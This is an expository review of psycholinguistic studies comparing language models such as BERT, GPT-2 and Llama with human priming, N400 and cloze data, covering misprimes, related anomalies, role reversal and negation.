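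The test was easy because, for all 50 targets, people had responded at least two-thirds of a standard deviation faster after the related prime. A network only had to separate obviously related words from unrelated ones. The models' networks did this as well as the human network, although at most 23% of the links were common to both. The researchers simulated the spreading, so the result concerns the associations the models produce when asked. It does not show whether one word primes another while a model processes text.

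### When a related word gets in the way

Some of the reversals in BERT were large. BERT-large gave "bacon" a probability of 0.78 in the sentence "she cooked up some eggs, ___, and toast" when "meteorite" came before the sentence. When "pork" came before it instead, "bacon" dropped out of the top five predictions, the lowest of which had a probability of 0.03. "Bacon" was therefore less than a twentieth as likely after "pork" as after "meteorite", a facilitation below −4 bits.

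In another sentence, a young artist spent many hours a day on something. BERT-large gave "painting" a probability of 0.79 after the prime "champagne" and 0.10 after "drawing", a change of about −3 bits. The model had repeated the second prime, giving "drawing" a probability of 0.88. Repetition doesn't explain the bacon sentence, in which the most likely words after the prime "pork" were "eggs", "potatoes", "tea", "pancakes" and "cheese".

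Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, had already found that BERT repeats misleading words. They took factual sentences that BERT-large completed correctly and put a "misprime" before each one, which was a wrong answer followed by a question mark. BERT-large completed "Birds can" with "fly", but it completed "Talk? Birds can" with "talk". The table shows how far accuracy fell from 100% for the largest group of facts and for a smaller group about birthplaces.

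| Misprime | Example before "Munich is located in" | Drop, 7,034 facts | Drop, 386 birthplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | "Dinosaurs?" | 22 points | 12 points |
| Correct answer to a similar question | "Somalia?" | 48 points | 45 points |
| Wrong answer that BERT-large had ranked highly | "Prussia?" | 60 points | 99.5 points |
| The same, followed by 20 short neutral sentences | "Prussia?" and remarks such as "Good to know." | 41 points | 98 points |

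These drops do not measure facilitation. Kassner and Schütze compared each misprimed sentence with the same sentence on its own, so a drop combines the effect of the particular word with the effect of adding any word. Random words lowered accuracy by 22 points in the larger group, so about 38 of the 60 points come from choosing a tempting wrong answer. They also kept only sentences that BERT-large had completed correctly, so accuracy could not rise.

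Misra and colleagues used a prime in both conditions and varied only its relation to the target. This isolates the effect of the relation, but it doesn't show whether the related prime made the target more likely than having no prime would. If the related prime "pork" halved the target's probability and the unrelated prime "meteorite" cut it to a quarter, facilitation would be positive even though both primes made the target less likely. The researchers therefore also counted how often the target was more probable with the related prime than with either the unrelated prime or no prime. In sentences with a constraint above 0.7, BERT-base met this stricter criterion with single-word primes for at most 49% of the items.

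People also show less priming in constraining contexts, and Misra and colleagues see a possible parallel with BERT. In the human experiment they cite, highly constraining sentences sped up responses only to the best completion. "Bacon" is the best completion of the breakfast sentence, but in BERT its probability fell.

### Repeated words in newer models

In *Automatic or Controlled?*, Ren and Wang (2026) tested more recent models with a simpler kind of priming, in which the prime and the target are the same word. They used seven base models and eight instruction-tuned ones from the Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma 2, Phi-4 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

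In one task, the models classified 182 nouns as living or nonliving. Each noun appeared four times, with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other items between appearances. Ren and Wang measured the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, and defined priming as the change in this margin since the noun's first appearance. In the other task, the models filled gaps in sentences from Peelle and colleagues' norms. Each of 21 words was the target in four different sentences, all of which predicted it only weakly. For example, "James had to see his doctor about his" could end in "rash", but also in "back" or "leg". Here priming was the change in the target's log-probability.

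Forty people did the classification task with ten of the nouns, and another 38 did a version of the gap-filling task.

| | Base models | Instruction-tuned models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, first to fourth appearance | +5.04 to +6.89 | −4.14 to +3.80 | 648 to 539 milliseconds |
| Gap filling, first to last appearance | +2.11 to +4.12 | +0.61 to +1.85 | Target supplied by 11.2% before and 41.7% after three exposures |
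| More items in between | No change | Weaker priming in most models | Weaker priming |

The negative figures, which Ren and Wang call interference, come from two of the eight instruction-tuned models and appear only in classification. In the Qwen 2.5 series, priming fell from +3.78 in the smallest instruction-tuned model to +2.31 in the second largest and −4.14 in the largest, which has 14 billion parameters. Size alone cannot explain this drop, because the instruction-tuned Phi-4 also has 14 billion parameters and showed the strongest priming of the eight, at +3.80. Besides their training, the instruction-tuned models differed from the base models in receiving their prompts in a chat format.

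Most of the priming in classification may come from copying earlier answers rather than from the repeated noun itself. The prompt contained the earlier nouns together with their answers, so when "tiger" came up again, a model could find "living" next to its first appearance and copy it. When Ren and Wang replaced the earlier answers with dots, priming in the base models fell to about 15% of its original size. In seven of the eight instruction-tuned models, a repeated noun now made the right answer less likely relative to the wrong one.

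Another check suggests that the word itself has a small effect. Ren and Wang taught the models to answer with the letters A and B, then swapped the letters so that copying an earlier answer would be wrong. Three of the seven base models, but none of the instruction-tuned models, still did better on nouns they had already seen than on new ones.

### Priming in the text that models write

All these tests measure probabilities at one position. In *Patterns of Priming in Production*, Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026) instead had seven base models complete openings such as "The lawyer saved the". The opening followed either a prime sentence, such as "The woman gave the book to the man" or "The woman gave the man the book", or no prime. The models used a grammatical pattern more often after a prime with that pattern than after a prime with the other pattern or no prime.

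Completions that repeated the pattern were also more similar to the prime in wording and meaning. For Phi-2, the average cosine similarity between prime and completion was 0.36 when the completion repeated the pattern and 0.26 when it did not. When the opening reused a noun from the prime, the averages were 0.48 and 0.36. The other six models showed the same tendency.

This is a correlation between two features of the output, and some of it follows from the design, because two sentences built around the pattern "gave ... to" will both contain those words. Pucci and colleagues also had no human completions of the same items for comparison.

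*Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair, 2024) measured the probability that GPT-2 and several models with about 7 billion parameters assigned to each word in the second sentence, to find where shared words increase priming. When the two sentences shared a noun, the extra priming appeared only at the repeated noun. Sharing a preposition such as "to" strongly increased priming in the models, whereas repeating such small words does not affect grammatical priming in people.

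### How far does the analogy go?

In a lexical decision task, people see the target and only have to recognize it. A language model divides a total probability of 1 among all the words that could fill the gap, so when "drawing" becomes more likely, other words must become less likely. A person recognizing "painting" faces no such trade-off. The distraction in BERT may therefore result from measuring prediction instead of recognition. A fairer human comparison would be a cloze task with a stray word before the sentence, which would test whether fewer people write "bacon" after reading "pork". Ren and Wang's gap-filling task comes closest to this. In that task, earlier exposure made the target more likely for people and for all 15 models.

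Digutsch and Kosinski avoided word probabilities for a similar reason. They argued that lexical decision has no sentence to complete, and that even a punctuation mark after the prime affects the result. In GPT-3, the log-probability of "race" was −10.27 after "car" and a space, −9.29 after "car" and a comma, and −6.52 after "car" and a hyphen. Measuring facilitation removes much of this problem, because the same punctuation follows both primes. Some of it remains, since BERT showed more facilitation when the prime came in a short sentence.

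Language models have only a loose counterpart to the decay of priming. In people, a prime's effect weakens as time passes and other words intervene. In a model, the prime stays in the input, and the model can use it directly however many words follow, as long as the text fits within the input limit. Ren and Wang showed how much base models rely on this by switching off attention heads, the components through which a model uses earlier parts of its input. Switching off the ten heads most closely linked to earlier appearances of the target cut priming in the base version of Llama 3 from 6.89 to 2.62, while switching off ten random heads left it at 6.12. Distance can still matter, as it did for BERT with the 20 neutral sentences in the larger group of facts. But since the prime is still in the input, any weakening reflects how the model weighs older text.

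Automaticity is harder to test in language models. Psychologists test for it by making the delay between prime and target too short for a strategy, and a model that produces a probability in a single pass has no comparable delay. Ren and Wang nevertheless describe base models as "automatic" and instruction-tuned models as "controlled", partly because priming in the base models did not weaken with more items between prime and target. Priming did weaken in their human participants, who would therefore count as controlled by the same standard, yet human repetition priming also fades in tasks that require no strategy. A closer match to Neely's experiment would be to state in the prompt that "body" will be followed by part of a building, then test whether "heart" still becomes more likely.

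Unlike cosines, probabilities can capture the direction of an association between words. The cosine between "stomach" and "ache" is the same whichever word comes first, but a model can assign a high probability to "ache" after "stomach" without doing the same for "stomach" after "ache". Misra and colleagues' materials included phrases in their usual order ("stomach" before "ache") and in reverse ("effect" before "cause"). However, a full stop and usually several other words separated the prime from the target, so "stomach" did not come directly before "ache" as it does when people see one word right after the other. This separation may partly explain why words from common phrases primed BERT less than synonyms did.

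## Do language models expect words that fit the event but not the sentence?

In most of the priming tests, the target made sense in its sentence, as "pilot" does in a sentence about what someone wants to become, whether or not an airplane has been mentioned. A related anomaly is a word that is related to the event described, or to the word readers expect, but makes no sense in the sentence. If a model gives a related anomaly a higher probability than an equally senseless word from another topic, the difference can't come from how well the words fit the sentence.

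### The mountain-biking scenarios

Metusalem, Kutas and colleagues (2010), in *Generalized Event Knowledge Activation During Online Language Comprehension*, wrote 72 three-sentence scenarios. The first two sentences establish a common event and the third contains the critical word. Myers (2024), in *Examining Age-Related Changes in Knowledge Use During Language Comprehension Using Brain Electrophysiology*, reproduces one in which Mike goes mountain biking, loses control and runs into a tree. The last sentence says it's a good thing he was wearing his "helmet", "dirt" or "table".

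To choose the expected endings, the researchers gave 30 students a cloze task and used the most common answers, which had an average cloze probability of 81%. Another 45 students pictured each event and listed up to five people or things likely to be there. The related anomaly was the highest-scoring item on this list that nobody had written in the cloze task and that did not make sense as an ending. The researchers moved the same words to other scenarios to create the unrelated anomalies, so the two sets did not differ in word length or frequency. They also matched the two anomalies in each scenario for animacy, so if one put a living being where only an object made sense, the other did too.

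Both kinds of anomaly therefore have a cloze probability of zero. But 30 answers are too few to show that readers expect "dirt" and "table" equally little.

Another thirty students then read the scenarios while electrodes recorded their brain activity. The last sentence appeared one word at a time, every 350 milliseconds. The N400 was smallest for the expected words, largest for the unrelated anomalies and in between for the related ones. Metusalem and colleagues concluded that readers activate a broad body of knowledge about an event, including parts that don't help with the sentence they are reading.

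*Generalized Event Knowledge Activation During Online Sentence Comprehension* (2012) also reports a second experiment, in which people read the final sentence without the first two. Hintz, Meyer and Huettig (2020), in *Activating words beyond the unfolding sentence*, illustrate the result with a baptism scenario in which the baby smiles when someone sprinkles her with "water", "priest" or "dentist". Without the opening sentences, the N400 no longer differed between anomalies that fit the event, such as "priest", and those that did not, such as "dentist", so the advantage of "priest" had come from those sentences. But removing them takes away the words "baptized" and "church" as well as the event, so the experiment does not show whether readers used knowledge of baptisms or a link between "church" and "priest".

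Metusalem and colleagues checked for such links in two ways. In published word-association norms, people shown the expected word gave the related anomaly about once in 2,000 responses and the unrelated one about once in 10,000, so a direct link from "helmet" to "dirt" is an unlikely cause. They also used latent semantic analysis, an early method of computing word vectors from text, to score how closely each critical word was associated with its whole context. Expected words averaged 0.276, related anomalies 0.268 and unrelated anomalies 0.220.

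The related anomalies were therefore more closely associated with their contexts than the unrelated ones. According to Hintz and colleagues, the 2012 researchers dropped the 12 scenarios with the largest gap and found the same three-way pattern. The researchers also argued that association is not really a rival explanation, because texts about events reflect how events go. That may be true, but it makes it harder to tell whether a reader relied on association or event knowledge. Expected words and related anomalies have almost the same association scores, so association of this kind might explain why "dirt" is easier than "table" but not why "helmet" is so much easier than "dirt".

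The result depends on the reader's age. *Age-related differences in processing event knowledge during real-time language comprehension* (Troyer, Myers and Federmeier, 2025) repeated the experiment with the same 72 scenarios and found the same pattern in 24 people aged 18 to 22. In 30 people aged 53 to 80, the N400 was smaller for expected words, as usual, but did not differ between related and unrelated anomalies. Their responses to the two kinds of anomaly differed only later, between 600 and 900 milliseconds. A model that shows the N400 pattern thus resembles the younger readers more than the older ones.

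### Eight models on three sets of sentences

Michaelov and Bergen ran these scenarios through eight models, along with sentences from two other N400 experiments, by Ito and colleagues (2016) and DeLong and colleagues (2019). In those two sets, the related anomaly is a word linked to the expected one. In one of Ito's sentences, Lydia can't eat any more because she is so "full" (expected), "half" (related) or "mild" (unrelated). In one of DeLong's, a commuter drives to work in her "car", "brakes" or "poetry". In both experiments, the related anomalies produced a smaller N400 than the unrelated ones.

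The models date from 2021 or earlier. For each model and set, Michaelov and Bergen tested whether related anomalies had lower surprisal than unrelated ones. The table gives the F statistic, which compares the difference between the two groups with the variation that difference doesn't explain. A value near zero means the test detected no difference, and a high value means the difference is reliable, though not necessarily large in bits.

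| Model | Type | Ito items | DeLong items | Metusalem items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Masked | 7.15 | below 0.1 | 77.1 |
| ALBERT | Masked | 20.6 | 6.3 | 78.7 |
| XLM-R | Masked, multilingual | 21.2 | 18.2 | 83.4 |
| RoBERTa | Masked | 60.8 | 50.7 | 188.1 |
| GPT-2 | Left-to-right | 64.0 | 120.7 | 211.5 |
| GPT-Neo | Left-to-right | 64.1 | 111.7 | 200.1 |
| GPT-J | Left-to-right | 62.5 | 132.6 | 265.5 |
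| XGLM | Left-to-right, multilingual | 72.6 | 122.4 | 222.5 |

In 23 of the 24 tests, related anomalies had reliably lower surprisal than unrelated ones. The exception was BERT on the DeLong items, where the two groups were indistinguishable (p = 0.93). Michaelov and Bergen point out that BERT is the weakest of the eight models, since every other model is larger, was trained on more text, or both. The input may also have contributed, because BERT and the other masked models received no text after the gap. In every set, all four masked models had lower F values than all four left-to-right models. BERT's result on the Metusalem items shows that it was sensitive to the topic of a longer text.

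The effect probably comes from training. Texts about mountain biking contain "dirt" far more often than "table", in all sorts of positions. When the next word is uncertain, giving some of the remaining probability to words from the topic raises the model's training loss only a little, and it lowers the loss when a sentence takes an unexpected turn. "Dirt" could even be a sensible next word, because the sentence might continue with "dirt-bike gloves", and neither a model nor a human reader can rule that out from the words so far.

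Michaelov and Bergen conclude that better models are more likely to show the effect, and nothing in these results suggests that it disappears as models improve.

### Is prediction enough to explain the effect?

Psycholinguists disagree about why people show related-anomaly effects. In an associative account, "biking" activates "dirt" through a link in memory, regardless of the sentence. DeLong and Kutas proposed instead that the effect is a by-product of prediction, which they called collateral facilitation. A reader who expects "car" has already activated parts of its meaning, so "brakes", which shares some of those parts, is easier to process. One objection is that activating words in advance takes energy, so an efficient predictor shouldn't activate words that make no sense.

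Michaelov and Bergen use the models to answer this objection. Language models are trained only to predict words. If a model still gives "dirt" a higher probability than "table", a predictive system can produce the effect without a separate associative mechanism. They argue from parsimony that related-anomaly effects alone give psychologists no reason to add such a mechanism to a theory of human reading. Because the models showed the effect both for words related to the event and for words related to the expected ending, one mechanism could produce both effects.

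The Ito items fit this argument well. In the sentence about Meg walking her dog, the related anomaly is "tail", but the models' input does not include the word "dog". Association could explain the advantage of "tail" only if "walk" and "park" activated "dog", which then activated "tail". A system that predicts the next word already completes the first step, because it predicts "dog".

The argument shows that prediction could produce the effect, but not that it does so in people, and Michaelov and Bergen say that their results don't directly prove this. A model trained only to predict may also still use association. Learning which words go together helps a model predict, and the priming tests suggest that models learn this. BERT gave "pilot" a higher probability after "airplane" even when the rest of the sentence gave hardly any clue. If a model predicts partly by using learned associations,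 its results can't show that prediction works without them, only that nobody has to build them in separately.

The same reasoning can also support the rival account, that association is sufficient to explain the difference between related and unrelated anomalies. Latent semantic analysis ignores word order and does not predict the next word, but it also gave the related anomalies higher scores. However, it did not score "helmet" clearly above "dirt", so prediction is the better explanation only when all three endings are considered together.

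Leaving out an associative mechanism makes a theory simpler only if psychologists don't need that mechanism to explain other findings. Hintz and colleagues describe an experiment by Van Petten with nonsense sentences, one of which says that when the moon is rusted it is available to buy many stars. The N400 to "stars", which is associated with "moon", was smaller than the N400 to a word with no associate in an equally senseless sentence, even though the sentence offers little to predict from. Michaelov and Bergen suspect that prediction may explain some such findings too. They suggest testing this directly by choosing related and unrelated anomalies with equal surprisal. If the N400 still differed between them, prediction as measured by the model would not be the whole explanation.

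Two results from human experiments make it seem less likely that a single mechanism produces both kinds of related-anomaly effect. In his dissertation, *Beyond the (Linguistically) Expected*, Metusalem flashed the critical words to one side of the visual field, so that one hemisphere received them first. Words related to the event had a smaller N400 only when the right hemisphere received them first. Myers contrasts this with work by Federmeier and Kutas that ties expectations about the next word mainly to the left hemisphere, and concludes that the two effects come from different networks. A single language model reproduces both effects, but this doesn't show that a single system in the brain produces them.

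The results from older readers are also difficult to explain if easier processing of related anomalies is an automatic by-product of easier processing of expected words. Older readers would then be expected to show both effects, but they showed only the second. A defender of collateral facilitation could reply that older people predict less, as other N400 studies suggest, and that they process expected words more easily only because those words fit once they appear.

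### Event knowledge against association in people

The human effect could come from knowledge of events or from associations between words, and which one it is determines what a model that reproduces the effect would be matching. Kim, Oines and Sikos (2015) argue for event knowledge in *Prediction during sentence comprehension is more than a sum of lexical associations*. They were responding to Chow and colleagues, who had argued that readers first predict a verb from the nouns attached to it, without regard to the nouns' roles.

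One of Chow's comparisons uses the same words in two different orders. In one version, an exterminator asks which neighbor the landlord had evicted, and in the other, a neighbor asks which exterminator the landlord had evicted. The N400 to "evicted" was smaller in the first. Adding up the associations of the earlier words would give both versions the same score, so readers must have used some information about how the words were combined.

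Kim and colleagues also compare "neighbor" with "realtor", which came before "evicted" in another of Chow's sentences and was a poor cue for it. Yet latent semantic analysis rates "realtor" as more closely associated with "evicted" than "neighbor" is, with scores of 0.2 and 0.08. Their explanation is that words together activate knowledge of events. "Realtor" and "landlord" bring to mind a property sale, whereas "tenant" and "landlord", the pair in a sentence where "evicted" was easier to process, bring to mind renting an apartment, where evictions happen. The point also applies beyond Chow's sentences, since someone who reads that Jane has paid no rent for six months will expect "evicted", although "Jane" is not associated with it. But the commentary contains no new experiment, and Kim and colleagues concede that the scores for these few words may not represent the whole set. Although they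 don't deny that word associations affect prediction, they claim that event knowledge adds something beyond the sum of those associations.

Rabs, Delogu and colleagues (2022) at Saarland University tried to measure the effects of event knowledge and word association separately. In *Situational expectancy or association?*, they argue that scenarios like Metusalem's confound the two. One scenario, about eating a box of something at the movies, contains several words associated with "popcorn", fewer with "soda" and none with "car", so counting associates predicts the same three-step pattern as event knowledge.

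In one of their own stories, Kathy plays Monopoly, counts her money and buys either Boardwalk, a property in the game, or cotton candy. Half the versions add that she played instead of going to the annual fair. The fair is associated with cotton candy, but mentioning it doesn't make cotton candy a more sensible purchase, because Kathy did not go. Each story had a counterpart with the two events swapped, so that every critical word was expected in one and unexpected in the other.

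The analysis covered 32 German speakers. When the story mentioned both events, the N400 was still larger for "cotton candy" than for "Boardwalk", so readers were using information about which event was taking place. But "cotton candy" produced a smaller N400 when the story mentioned the fair than when it did not, so association also helped. A second experiment, with the order of the two events reversed, gave the same results.

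Hintz and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They first placed associated words in a text about a coherent event, then in sentences that did not together describe one. Unexpected words related to the context had a smaller N400 in both cases, but the reduction was weaker without a coherent event.

Association can even prevent a violation from increasing the N400. Rabs and colleagues describe an earlier Saarland experiment in which John either enters or leaves a restaurant and soon opens the menu. People don't normally open a menu after leaving a restaurant, but the N400 to "menu" was no larger after "left" than after "entered". It was larger when John had entered an apartment.

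The results of these experiments are hard to explain by word association alone or by event knowledge alone. Michaelov and Bergen gave the models the complete scenarios, with no counterpart to Hintz's incoherent sentences or to the fair that Kathy did not visit. Lower surprisal for "dirt" could therefore reflect a representation of a biking accident or just the words "mountain biking". Lower surprisal for "cotton candy" after a mention of the fair would not necessarily mean that a model had processed the story incorrectly, since a writer who mentions a fair may well return to it.

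### Human-like and mistaken at once

A model that gives "dirt" a higher probability than "table" succeeds when judged against the N400, but the distinction has no basis in fact, because cyclists wear neither. Kassner and Schütze judged BERT by factual accuracy when they counted it as a failure that the model completed "Talk? Birds can" with "talk". There too, the context made a word more probable without making it more correct. Whether a researcher reports a human-like effect or an error can depend entirely on what the model is supposed to do.

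People in the Monopoly experiment applied both standards. After each story, Rabs and colleagues asked participants how well the last sentence fitted, from 1 (very good) to 4 (very bad). Stories ending in an unexpected purchase averaged 3.4 when the other event had been mentioned and 3.5 when it had not. Association changed participants' brain responses within half a second but barely changed their ratings. Hearing about the fair can make "cotton candy" a little easier to process without making people believe that Kathy bought any.

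For words that fit the event but not the sentence, surprisal resembles the early brain response, the N400. Michaelov and Bergen suggest that language models may generally be more likely to make predictions like those behind the N400 than ones that match cloze answers. They find this encouraging because models may have learned something functionally similar to what people use. They also think language modeling alone may be limited, because understanding a text involves much more than the prediction the N400 reflects.

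An F statistic doesn't show how serious the error is, because that depends on the probabilities the model gives each word. In an invented example, a model gives "helmet" a probability of 1/2, "dirt" 1/16,384 and "table" 1/262,144. The surprisals are 1, 14 and 18 bits, so "dirt" is 16 times as likely as "table", and a difference of that size across 72 scenarios could easily be reliable. Yet the model would write "helmet" about 8,000 times for every "dirt". The error would be more serious if relatedness made an impossible word more probable than an unusual but possible one, but none of the three sets was built to make that comparison.

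## Do language models use common sense, roles and negation when predicting a word?

A high probability for "dirt" in the mountain-biking story can count as human-like or mistaken, depending on the human measure used for comparison. Ettinger built her tests of BERT around such disagreements. She looked for experiments in which people make a distinction when they have time to think, but the N400 reflects it weakly or not at all. She expected a model that uses only part of the context to make mistakes on the same items.

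She compared BERT's predictions with considered human responses, using cloze answers for two of her three test sets and the truth of the completed sentence for the third. She wanted to know what information BERT uses in its predictions, and stated that she was not testing whether it is a realistic model of a human reader. She tested BERT-base (110 million parameters) and BERT-large (340 million).

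### Working out what happened

The common-sense items come from the experiment by Federmeier and Kutas that also supplied the palms, pines and tulips. In the first sentence of one item, a man complains that he couldn't get the red color off his face after a woman kissed him. In the second, he finally asks her to stop wearing that "lipstick", "mascara" or "bracelet", depending on the version. Almost anything a person can wear would fit the second sentence, so a reader has to work out from the first what left the mark.

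People easily predict the expected endings, which have an average cloze probability of 74%, against 0.4% for words from the same category, such as "mascara", and 0.1% for words like "bracelet". Yet the N400 was smaller for "mascara" than for "bracelet", and for "pines" than for "tulips".

Ettinger used 34 of these contexts, the number given in her 2019 preprint, each with three endings, which the 2020 journal version counts as 102 items. To find out what BERT relied on, she also shuffled the words of the first sentence, cut the second sentence to the two words before the gap, or did both. The table gives the percentage of contexts in which the expected word was BERT's top prediction or among its top five. The figures for shuffled sentences are averages over 100 shuffles.

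| Context | Base, top 1 | Large, top 1 | Base, top 5 | Large, top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 23.5 | 35.3 | 52.9 | 52.9 |
| First sentence shuffled | 14.1 | 17.4 | 36.1 | 39.2 |
| Second sentence cut | 14.7 | 17.6 | 35.3 | 32.4 |
| Both | 8.1 | 10.0 | 22.1 | 21.3 |

Both changes lowered BERT's scores, so it was using the order of words in the first sentence and the more distant words in the second. But BERT-large kept about three-quarters of its top-five score when the words of the first sentence were shuffled. Many of the items it still got right contain a word closely tied to the answer, such as "checkmate" for "chess" or "stone-washed" for "jeans". The drop may also overstate how much BERT inferred from the intact text, because shuffled sentences are unlike anything in its training data.

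BERT did better when Ettinger compared only the three endings. BERT-base gave the expected word the highest probability in 73.5% of contexts and BERT-large in 79.4%, though the figures fell to 44.1% and 58.8% when she required a lead of more than 0.01 in probability. This comparison doesn't show whether "mascara" was more probable than "bracelet", so we can't tell from it whether BERT's probabilities resembled the N400 in this respect.

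The wrong answers usually fit the second sentence but not the first. In one item, Pablo wants to cut lumber for some shelves, and the model must predict what he asks to borrow from his neighbor. BERT-large's top five answers were "car", "house", "room", "truck" and "apartment", which a person might borrow but not use to cut wood. For an item about an animal at the zoo with natural black and white stripes, the top five included "cat", "person" and "bird" but not "zebra".

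Later models seem to depend less on words like "checkmate". Jacobs and Grobol (2026) report in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* that larger models are less sensitive to which words occur together, and that their predictions are closer in meaning to human cloze answers. Even the best models give the human answers too little probability.

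### Who served whom

The role-reversal set consists of 44 pairs of sentences from Chow and colleagues, including the pair about the waitress and the customer. Both nouns usually refer to people or animals, so a model can't rely on only one of them being able to act, as it could in "The laptop bought the teacher". The N400 to "served" is about the same in either noun order. But a verb's cloze probability was on average 23 percentage points higher with the nouns in the right order than in the wrong one.

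BERT-base scored 75.0% on pairs and 27.3% for top-five accuracy, while BERT-large scored 86.4% and 37.5%. BERT-base's pair score fell to 31.8% when Ettinger required a lead of more than 0.01.

Ettinger again removed information to see what the predictions depended on. Replacing "customer" with "one", as in "which one the waitress had", cut BERT-large's top-five accuracy from 37.5% to 18.2%. Replacing "waitress" with "other" cut it to 21.6%. BERT-base's accuracy fell less, from 27.3% to 26.1% and 22.7% respectively. Apparently, BERT-large was combining the two nouns, while BERT-base got most of its correct answers from one or the other.

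The models' top predictions show the same difference. When the missing verb describes what a bear had done to a girl, both models predict "attacked" and "killed". When the girl acts on the bear instead, BERT-base still predicts "killed" and "bitten", whereas BERT-large switches to "taken", "left", "entered", "found" and "chosen". But "served" remains the top prediction of both models when a customer acts on a waitress, even though BERT-large gives it a probability 0.6 lower than when the waitress acts on the customer. Ettinger concludes that BERT can distinguish the two orders but has too little information about what customers do to waitresses.

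Accuracy is low partly because people disagree about how to complete many of the sentences. BERT-large's top five predictions included the most common human answer 52.9% of the time in the quarter of items where people agreed most, compared with 28.0% in the quarter where they agreed least.

Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024), in *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles*, tested whether models react to roles in the same circumstances as people. They measured the surprisal of the verb in GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa for three kinds of change:

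| Change | Example | Human N400 at the verb | Models' surprisal at the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the nouns | which waitress the customer served | About the same | No reliable rise in the smallest GPT-2, some rise in larger models |
| Replace a noun | which readers (not "illustrator") the author had hired | Larger | Higher |
| Change the verb form | the hearty meal was devouring (not "devoured") | About the same | Much higher |

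The smallest GPT-2 seems to model the N400 well on the swapped nouns, but not on the meal example. People's early responses are insensitive to roles in both cases, while every model, including the smallest GPT-2, responded more strongly to "devouring" than to any of the other changes. A model can do this without representing who eats and who gets eaten, because "meal was devoured" is a more common sequence of words than "meal was devouring". Lee and colleagues also suspect that the models use cues from particular words rather than a general representation of roles.

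They also checked whether GPT-2 had mixed up the two nouns, using the attention head that gave the most weight to the subject when the model processed the verb. In the smallest GPT-2, this head gave about 53% of its attention to the subject and 18% to the object, and swapping the nouns barely changed these figures. So information about who is doing what seems to be available but has little influence on which verb the model predicts. Attention weights are only indirect evidence of what a model uses. Still, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, found something similar in four models. Some attention heads reliably captured the roles, but roles affected the models' representations of sentences less than they affect people's.

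### A robin is not a bird

The negation set is based on a 1983 experiment by Fischler and colleagues. People read that a robin is, or is not, a "bird" or a "tree". The N400 was smaller for "bird" than for "tree" with or without the negation, even though "A robin is not a bird" is false. Ettinger made 72 such sentences from 18 nouns. She judged endings by whether they made the sentence true, because "A robin is not a" has too many possible endings for cloze answers to be useful.

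She added 64 items from a later experiment by Nieuwland and Kuperberg, who suspected that the earlier results were due to how odd the sentences were. Half of the new items are things someone might say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very easy". The others are less natural, such as "Vitamins and proteins aren't very bad". This makes 136 items in all. The table shows how often BERT gave the true ending a higher probability than the false one.

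| Sentences | Comparisons | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A robin is a" | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| "A robin is not a" | 18 | 0% | 0% |
| Natural, without "not" | 8 | 62.5% | 75% |
| Natural, with "not" | 8 | 87.5% | 100% |
| Less natural, without "not" | 8 | 75% | 75% |
| Less natural, with "not" | 8 | 0% | 0% |

BERT's top five predictions for openings such as "A robin is a" always included the right category, in this case "bird". Whenever the category wasn't the top prediction, BERT had repeated the noun, as in "A daisy is a daisy". Adding "not" to the opening hardly changed the predictions. For example, BERT-large's top prediction after "A hammer is not an" was "object".

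The good results on natural sentences are hard to interpret. Ettinger doubts that naturalness helped BERT, and thinks it more likely that such statements are common in its training text. If "isn't very easy" appears often in that text, a model can do well on the sentence about smokers without capturing how "not" changes the meaning. BERT-large's top five predictions also contained contradictions. Both "difficult" and "easy" were among its completions for "quitting is very", and "romantic" was among its completions for a fast food dinner on a first date, both with and without the negation.

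Even a perfect predictor might not prefer "tree" after "A robin is not a", because hardly anyone has a reason to write that a robin is not a tree. People usually deny things that somebody might believe, so the next word is more likely to be another kind of bird. BERT learned to predict probable words, and negated sentences often give little indication of what comes next. Ettinger similarly suggests that predictive models may not be equipped to learn what "not" implies.

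### Failing one standard by meeting another

Because of the selection rule, no model can match both human measures on these items, so whether BERT seems "human-like" depends on the measure. BERT's 0% on the robin sentences is a complete failure if the standard is truth, but the same probabilities are a success as a model of the N400, which also favors "bird" after "not". On role reversal, BERT-large usually favors the right order, which agrees with the cloze answers but not with the N400.

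A larger model can therefore match one aspect of human comprehension better and another worse. Lee and colleagues found that larger models distinguished the swapped nouns more clearly. They describe these models as closer to people's final interpretations, while the smallest GPT-2 was closer to the early brain response.

Even on negation, BERT's predictions only roughly match the N400. Nieuwland and Kuperberg found that, in natural negated sentences, the N400 was larger for false words than for true ones, and BERT also did well on these sentences. In less natural negated sentences, the N400 was about the same for both, but BERT preferred the false word every time. A person who shows no early difference will still notice later that the sentence is false, whereas BERT's prediction has no later stage at which it could be corrected.

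### What larger test sets changed

Ettinger warned that her sets were small and that other wordings might give other results. Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky (2023), in *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story*, expanded two of the sets. They had GPT-3 write new sentences in the style of the originals, then discarded about two-thirds of the role sentences and seven-eighths of the negation sentences by hand, which left 750 pairs for each test. They made another 770 negation pairs by putting nouns from published lists of categories into the robin template.

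Top-five accuracy fell sharply in most of the 22 models tested. The first pair of columns below covers role reversal. The other three cover only sentences without "not", so they measure whether a model knows the category.

| Model | Roles, original | Roles, enlarged | Categories, original | Categories, template | Categories, GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 37.5% | 21.5% | 100% | 65.1% | 53.8% |
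| RoBERTa-large | 55.7% | 26.1% | 94.4% | 63.4% | 53.7% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge (version 2) | 50.0% | 29.0% | 100% | 42.9% | 45.3% |
| GPT-3 | 44.4% | 24.6% | 94.4% | 65.9% | 63.3% |

The models also ranked differently on the enlarged role set, where RoBERTa-large fell behind ALBERT-xxlarge after leading it by only five of 88 sentences on the original set. GPT-3 predicted the target verb in only about a quarter of the sentences it had written itself.

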